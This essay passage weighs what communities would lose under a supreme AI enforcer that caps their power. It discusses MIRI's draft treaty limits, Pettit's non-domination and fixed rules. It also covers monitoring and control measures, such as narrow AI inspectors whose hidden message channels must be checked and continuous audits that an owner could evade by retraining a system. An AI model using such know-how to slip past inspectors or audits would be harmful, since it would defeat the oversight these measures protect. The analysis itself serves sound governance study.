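Members give up some autonomy to keep the enforcer ahead of them. They accept caps on their power and admit inspectors, and they may have to keep admitting inspectors after they secede. This loss matters a great deal because the point of a patchwork is to let communities live by their own values, and some communities would lose far more autonomy than others.

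### What three communities would lose

A cap on power can limit a community's autonomy in several ways. The community may have to give up projects that need advanced AI, such as scientific research, enhancing its people's minds or expanding into space. It loses some privacy because inspectors have to see what it is building. It also becomes less able to resist the enforcer and has less bargaining power when members revise the rules.

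Imagine three communities. The first is a farming commune that uses simple tools. The second is a research society that values discovery above comfort and uses the best AI it can get. The third believes its highest duty is to create minds greater than its own.

| Loss | Farming commune | Research society | Makers of greater minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Any that need AI above the cap | Its main purpose |
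| Privacy | Little, since it has few computers | Unfinished work, code and data | The work it holds most sacred |
| Ability to resist the enforcer | None, since it never had any | Some | Probably a great deal |
| Bargaining power | Almost none | Some | Probably a great deal |

The commune may even gain autonomy, because without an enforcer it would have to arm itself or buy protection from a stronger neighbour. Under an enforcer, it could keep its horses without fearing that its neighbours would one day take its land with the help of robots. One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* thought enforced peace might also reduce the pressure on states to compete economically, which could otherwise push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI.

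The research society loses a lot if its questions need AI more powerful than the cap allows, and very little if they don't. By contrast, money or land would not make up for what the makers of greater minds lose, just as a tax cut would not console a devout town for the closure of its church.

### Ceilings that stay put and ceilings that rise

Suppose the enforcer has 100 units of capability, each community may have 10, and the research society wants to run a project that needs 50. Under an absolute cap of 10 units, the society can never start the project. If the cap is instead relative, at 10 percent of the enforcer's capability, the society can start once the enforcer reaches 500 units, which takes about six years at 30 percent growth a year.

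The relative cap is better for the project, but it makes the society's growth depend on the enforcer's. The enforcer might stop growing because it can't be sure that its next version would keep the same aims. The society would then have to stop too, however well it had behaved. The society could also never grow out of this dependence, because the cap always limits it to a tenth of the enforcer's strength.

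How a cap affects the third community depends on the exact wording of its creed. A rising cap may eventually allow the community to create minds greater than human ones, if that is all it wants. But if it wants to create the greatest mind in existence, a relative cap permanently prevents that, because the enforcer will always be ahead. An absolute cap also prevents it unless the enforcer accepts a ceiling no higher than everyone else's, in which case the enforcer would no longer be supreme.

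An absolute cap has one advantage for autonomy, which is that a community knows its limit without having to track what the enforcer does. If the enforcer's capability also stays fixed, the gap between the two never widens. But every community gives up any power above the cap for as long as the rule lasts.

### A cap in writing

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows what an absolute cap might involve in practice. They want to stop everyone from building ASI until people know how to do it safely, so governments, rather than an AI, would enforce the treaty.

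The main limits apply to the number of operations, or basic calculations, that a computer performs while training an AI:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, apart from specific exemptions |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

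DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using models like this but could not train new ones at that scale.

A community could keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would notice the limit. Before a training run in the middle band, the developer would have to hand over its code and let inspectors examine its data. A government that suspected a secret project in another country could ask the treaty's council for a challenge inspection. If the council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. The council could order at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country.

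The treaty would also restrict research. Anyone who wanted to develop much better ways to train general-purpose AI, or design more efficient AI chips, would need permission. If the treaty's officials banned a line of research outright, nobody could fund, publish or teach it. To check compliance, inspectors might interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues think restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that without these restrictions, better training methods would soon make the limits on computing too loose.

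The treaty would barely affect the farming commune. The research society could still use AI to look for new drugs or materials, because the treaty permits work on specific applications, and a medical system might even get an exemption from the training limit. But the society's computer scientists might have to abandon their field. The ban could also extend to connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, if that research seemed likely to lead to ASI, and this might end a project to enhance human minds. The makers of greater minds could not teach their methods to the next generation.

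A member that suspected someone of trying to build ASI would normally start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would have promised in advance not to retaliate. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the attack as a pretext to take territory or change the government. The council would review the attack, but possibly only afterwards. Leaving the treaty would not restore a country's freedom to build advanced AI, since it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it pursued ASI.

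At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council. Together they could amend the treaty for everyone, and they could ignore other members' proposals. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where power lies today and that a small council can adapt more quickly. They concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers, but they consider the alternative worse, because one to ten people might control the first ASI. Even if they are right about that, a small country would be subject to a limit it had no vote on.

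### A master who leaves people alone

The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom shows what is troubling about this. The more familiar idea is non-interference, where people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Pettit thinks freedom requires non-domination, where nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not anyone uses it. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) describes this as not being subject to someone else's will, "even a benevolent other".

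The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains the difference with the example of a kind slave-owner who usually leaves his slaves alone. If freedom is only non-interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, and a slave who learned to flatter his master would become freer because the master would interfere with him less. Most people find this absurd, because although the slave's life has improved, he still belongs to someone who could start whipping him tomorrow.

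Colonies raise the same problem. An empire might neglect a distant colony so thoroughly that the colonists hardly notice its rule. After independence, their own government might pass many more laws and so interfere with them more, yet few people would say that independence had made them less free. The English writer Joseph Priestley made a similar point about the American colonies in 1769, when he wrote that a power that can make people pay one penny can make them pay their last.

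A benevolent supreme enforcer could resemble that neglectful empire. Suppose it never interferes with the farming commune in 300 years. If it could have closed the commune's school at any time and nobody could have stopped it, the commune was never free in Pettit's sense. Pettit (2016) argues in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* that no people should be dominated by other states or by an international agency, and an AI enforcer would be such an agency.

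Some critics reply that non-domination is just a more obscure name for security against interference. They would say the enforcer makes the commune freer if it had a one-in-a-million chance of abusing the commune in any year, while neighbours would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of invading without an enforcer. Pettit thinks security is not enough, because even a reliably kind master has power over others. He would reduce that power instead of improving the master's character.

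The critics' comparison still matters, because communities in a patchwork without an enforcer may have many masters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with no law between them are at the mercy of whoever is stronger. Pettit and other republicans therefore believe that good laws create freedom. A commune next to a heavily armed great power is already dominated. An enforcer would replace many potential masters with one, which is an improvement only if something controls the enforcer.

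Non-domination also leaves out part of what the makers of greater minds would lose. An enforcer's rules could be clear, fair and impossible to abuse, and still forbid the one thing this community cares about. A complete account of autonomy has to include ordinary interference too.

Another dispute is over Pettit's claim that only representative states can object to domination by outsiders. *The Domination of States* (2016) rejects this claim because anyone who dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people. Many communities in a patchwork might be unrepresentative, including strict religious islands and Yarvin's shareholder-owned realms. If Pettit is right, their governments would have no grounds to object to domination by a supreme enforcer. The 2016 article is more persuasive here, since residents with no vote at home do not become freer when a second power they cannot control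 rules over their government.

### Rules the enforcer cannot change

A supporter of the enforcer might reply that a slave-owner can change his mind, but the founders could give the enforcer rules that it cannot alter at will. Its power would then no longer be arbitrary.

Whether this works depends on what "arbitrary" means, and philosophers have proposed two tests. Under the procedural test, power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone knows. Under the democratic test, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Pettit illustrates the democratic test with Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but she still controls his power because she set the terms and can get the key back by giving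 notice.

An enforcer with fixed rules might pass the procedural test, but only if it kept those rules under a wide range of conditions, including ones its founders never imagined. If it improves itself, each new version must keep them too, and members far weaker than the enforcer may struggle to check that each one does.

Rules also can't cover every case, so somebody always has some discretion. Under the MIRI draft, for example, officials could halt an approved training run if it showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and they would have to decide what counts as worrisome. Republicans usually respond to such discretion by making officials give public reasons and letting people challenge their decisions before an impartial body. But that body could not force an AI enforcer to obey its rulings, so this protection would depend on the enforcer's design, even if the enforcer explained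 every decision in detail and obeyed every ruling against it.

The democratic test is harder to pass. If nobody can change the rules, the founders control everyone born later. If a few great powers can change them, those powers dominate the smaller communities through the enforcer. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. The research society might therefore suddenly lose a project because of a decision it had no part in.

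Andrea's arrangement suggests a better option, in which all the communities could agree on the enforcer's rules and keep the power to change them, or to retire the enforcer, after a delay. They might require a two-thirds vote and a second vote a year later, so that a brief panic could not leave everyone unprotected. Each community would have only a share of the control, as citizens do in a democracy.

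Fixed rules therefore make the enforcer more predictable, but they remove domination only if the communities also control the rules. That control would still be less secure than Yunker wanted, because members would have no arms to defend it if the enforcer stopped obeying them.

### Agents of the enforcer

Members might retain more autonomy if the enforcer let them keep powerful technology and restricted only how they used it. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* discussed a version of this in 1965, in which disarmed states would keep their arms factories but run them only as agents of the world body. Supporters of this arrangement hoped it would preserve the states' autonomy.

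The article replied, "Agency is not the same as autonomy." A state that may run its factory only on someone else's orders still has the factory but cannot decide how to use it. Any state could also cripple the peace force by withholding supplies.

The first objection is convincing for a tank factory, which has only one use, but a data centre has thousands. Under the MIRI draft, private owners could keep their data centres and choose what to run on them, as long as inspectors could tell that it was not forbidden. Outsiders could veto the research society's work but could not give it orders, which would leave it much freer than an agent. The difference shrinks as more activities need approval. If inspectors had to approve every experiment, the society could pursue only questions that outsiders already found acceptable.

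The second objection also applies to AI. If communities hosted the enforcer's computers, they could switch them off. Members who want some control over the enforcer might like that, but the enforcer would then depend on the communities it has to restrain.

### Three ways to lower the cost

The enforcer might be able to keep the peace with lighter limits. The main obstacle is that the same tool can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes, a problem known as dual use.

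Inspectors could search for a single thing and forget everything else. The MIRI draft partly does this. Inspectors at a training site could not take data away, the operators would log what the inspectors looked at, and after a challenge inspection the inspectors would report only what mattered to the treaty. Human inspectors would still remember the rest. An AI inspector could answer one question, such as whether a training run broke the limit, and the community could then delete it. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so twenty inspections a year would reveal at most 20 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store three letters. The two sides would need to agree on the question beforehand and check that the inspector had no other way to send a message.

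If the inspector forgot everything it saw, a community could split a forbidden project into parts that each looked harmless, so the inspector would have to pass on a running total. A falsely accused community would also need evidence to defend itself, and might keep a sealed copy of the inspector's records. Dual use makes narrow inspection harder, but not impossible. An inspector can count the operations in a training run without knowing their purpose, but whether a laboratory is working toward a vaccine or a weapon may depend on what its researchers intend, and the inspector might have to read their messages to find out.

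A second option is to limit weapons but not intelligence. Members who build more intelligent minds would then lose very little autonomy. A protocol to a 1980s weapons convention takes this approach to lasers. It bans the use of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently but still allows surgical lasers. Scher and colleagues point out that the protocol does not try to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident, which would be far too lenient for ASI.

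A cap on weapons fails for the most dangerous dual-use technologies because they can be turned into weapons before the enforcer has time to notice and respond. Converting a tractor factory to make tanks takes months, and inspectors could easily see it happening, but an AI that designs medicines might be able to design a deadly virus the same afternoon. A cap could therefore be enough for tanks and warships, but the enforcer would still need some control over the most capable AI.

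It would help if the enforcer could limit only AI systems with dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer this to a limit on computing, but nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it.

The third option is to audit AI systems instead of banning them, as Neyman suggests. The treaty would audit training runs in its middle band, and its officials could also test the finished models. Audits are much better than a ban for the makers of greater minds, who could build any mind that the enforcer could understand and found to be safe.

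Audits can still work on dual-use systems, but they have to be continuous, because after a system honestly passes, its owner could retrain it or give it a harmful task disguised as a harmless one. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than to verify that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. The auditor would have to supervise the system's daily work, which could reduce the community's privacy more than a ban on training would.

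The community could avoid some of this by building an AI that refuses to help with attacks. The auditor would check once that the AI refuses, and afterwards check only that nobody had altered the system. The research society would probably accept that, but the makers of greater minds might object that they didn't want to create a mind with someone else's veto built into it.

### Do most communities need to be powerful?

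Defenders of caps can argue that most values do not require having more power than others. A family that wants a good home, friends and interesting work needs a certain amount of wealth, but does not need to be richer or stronger than the family next door. If this is true of most communities, a relative cap does little to stop them from getting what they want, as long as everyone keeps getting richer.

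Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* has a simple model that helps to test this. In it, "easygoers" have modest wants. They might want a pleasant life for everyone in the Milky Way and care little about distant galaxies. Two other groups always want more. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings, and "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. The makers of greater minds could be bodhisattvas or rivals, depending on whether they are right about what is valuable.

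In the model, everyone bids for space in an auction. Easygoers buy what is nearby, and bodhisattvas and rivals divide the rest. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal wealth, the bodhisattvas get B/(B + R) of that remainder. With one of each, the bodhisattva gets half. If a cap kept the bodhisattva at a tenth of the rival's wealth, its share would fall to one-eleventh. A cap that held both back equally would leave the shares unchanged. Communities that want as much space as possible therefore have a strong interest in their relative wealth and in a cap that applies equally to everyone.

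It is uncertain how many people are easygoers. Forethought thinks that most people today have modest wants and care little about distant galaxies, but that they may want much more after reflection, or once technology lets one person enjoy enormous resources. A permanent cap based on what people want today could therefore serve their descendants badly.

Even a community with modest wants may need powerful AI to work out what it believes. Forethought suggests that people with rare values could use AI to develop the best version of those values and persuade others. People without such AI would depend on the goodwill of those who have it. This is a reason to set a generous cap on members' power, but not to let every community match the enforcer, because a small community could develop its philosophy with an AI far weaker than the world's strongest.

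The model also includes "destroyers", who would ruin everything if they could. If one power-holder in a million is a destroyer, the chance of having at least one is about 1 percent among 10,000 power-holders and 63 percent among a million. With destroyers in the model, adding power-holders helps only up to about 10,000, compared with somewhere between 100,000 and a million without them. An enforcer that reliably stopped destroyers would therefore let the world benefit from many more independent centres of power. This supports a narrow limit on the ability to cause a catastrophe, but not a broad limit on everything else a community might do with AI.

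These numbers are rough guesses, and Forethought considers it rather unlikely that a single actor could destroy so much. The model also assumes that power-holders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. Members of one community are usually more alike than that, so a patchwork with 10,000 powerful residents in three communities would be much less diverse than that number suggests.

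If most communities have modest wants, the few that want to build greater minds could lose every vote on how strict the cap should be. The farming commune loses nothing when the enforcer tightens the cap, so it has no reason to vote against a limit that is stricter than safety requires. To protect the minority, the founders could require the enforcer to show, before it forbids a project, that an audit or a narrower limit would not be enough.
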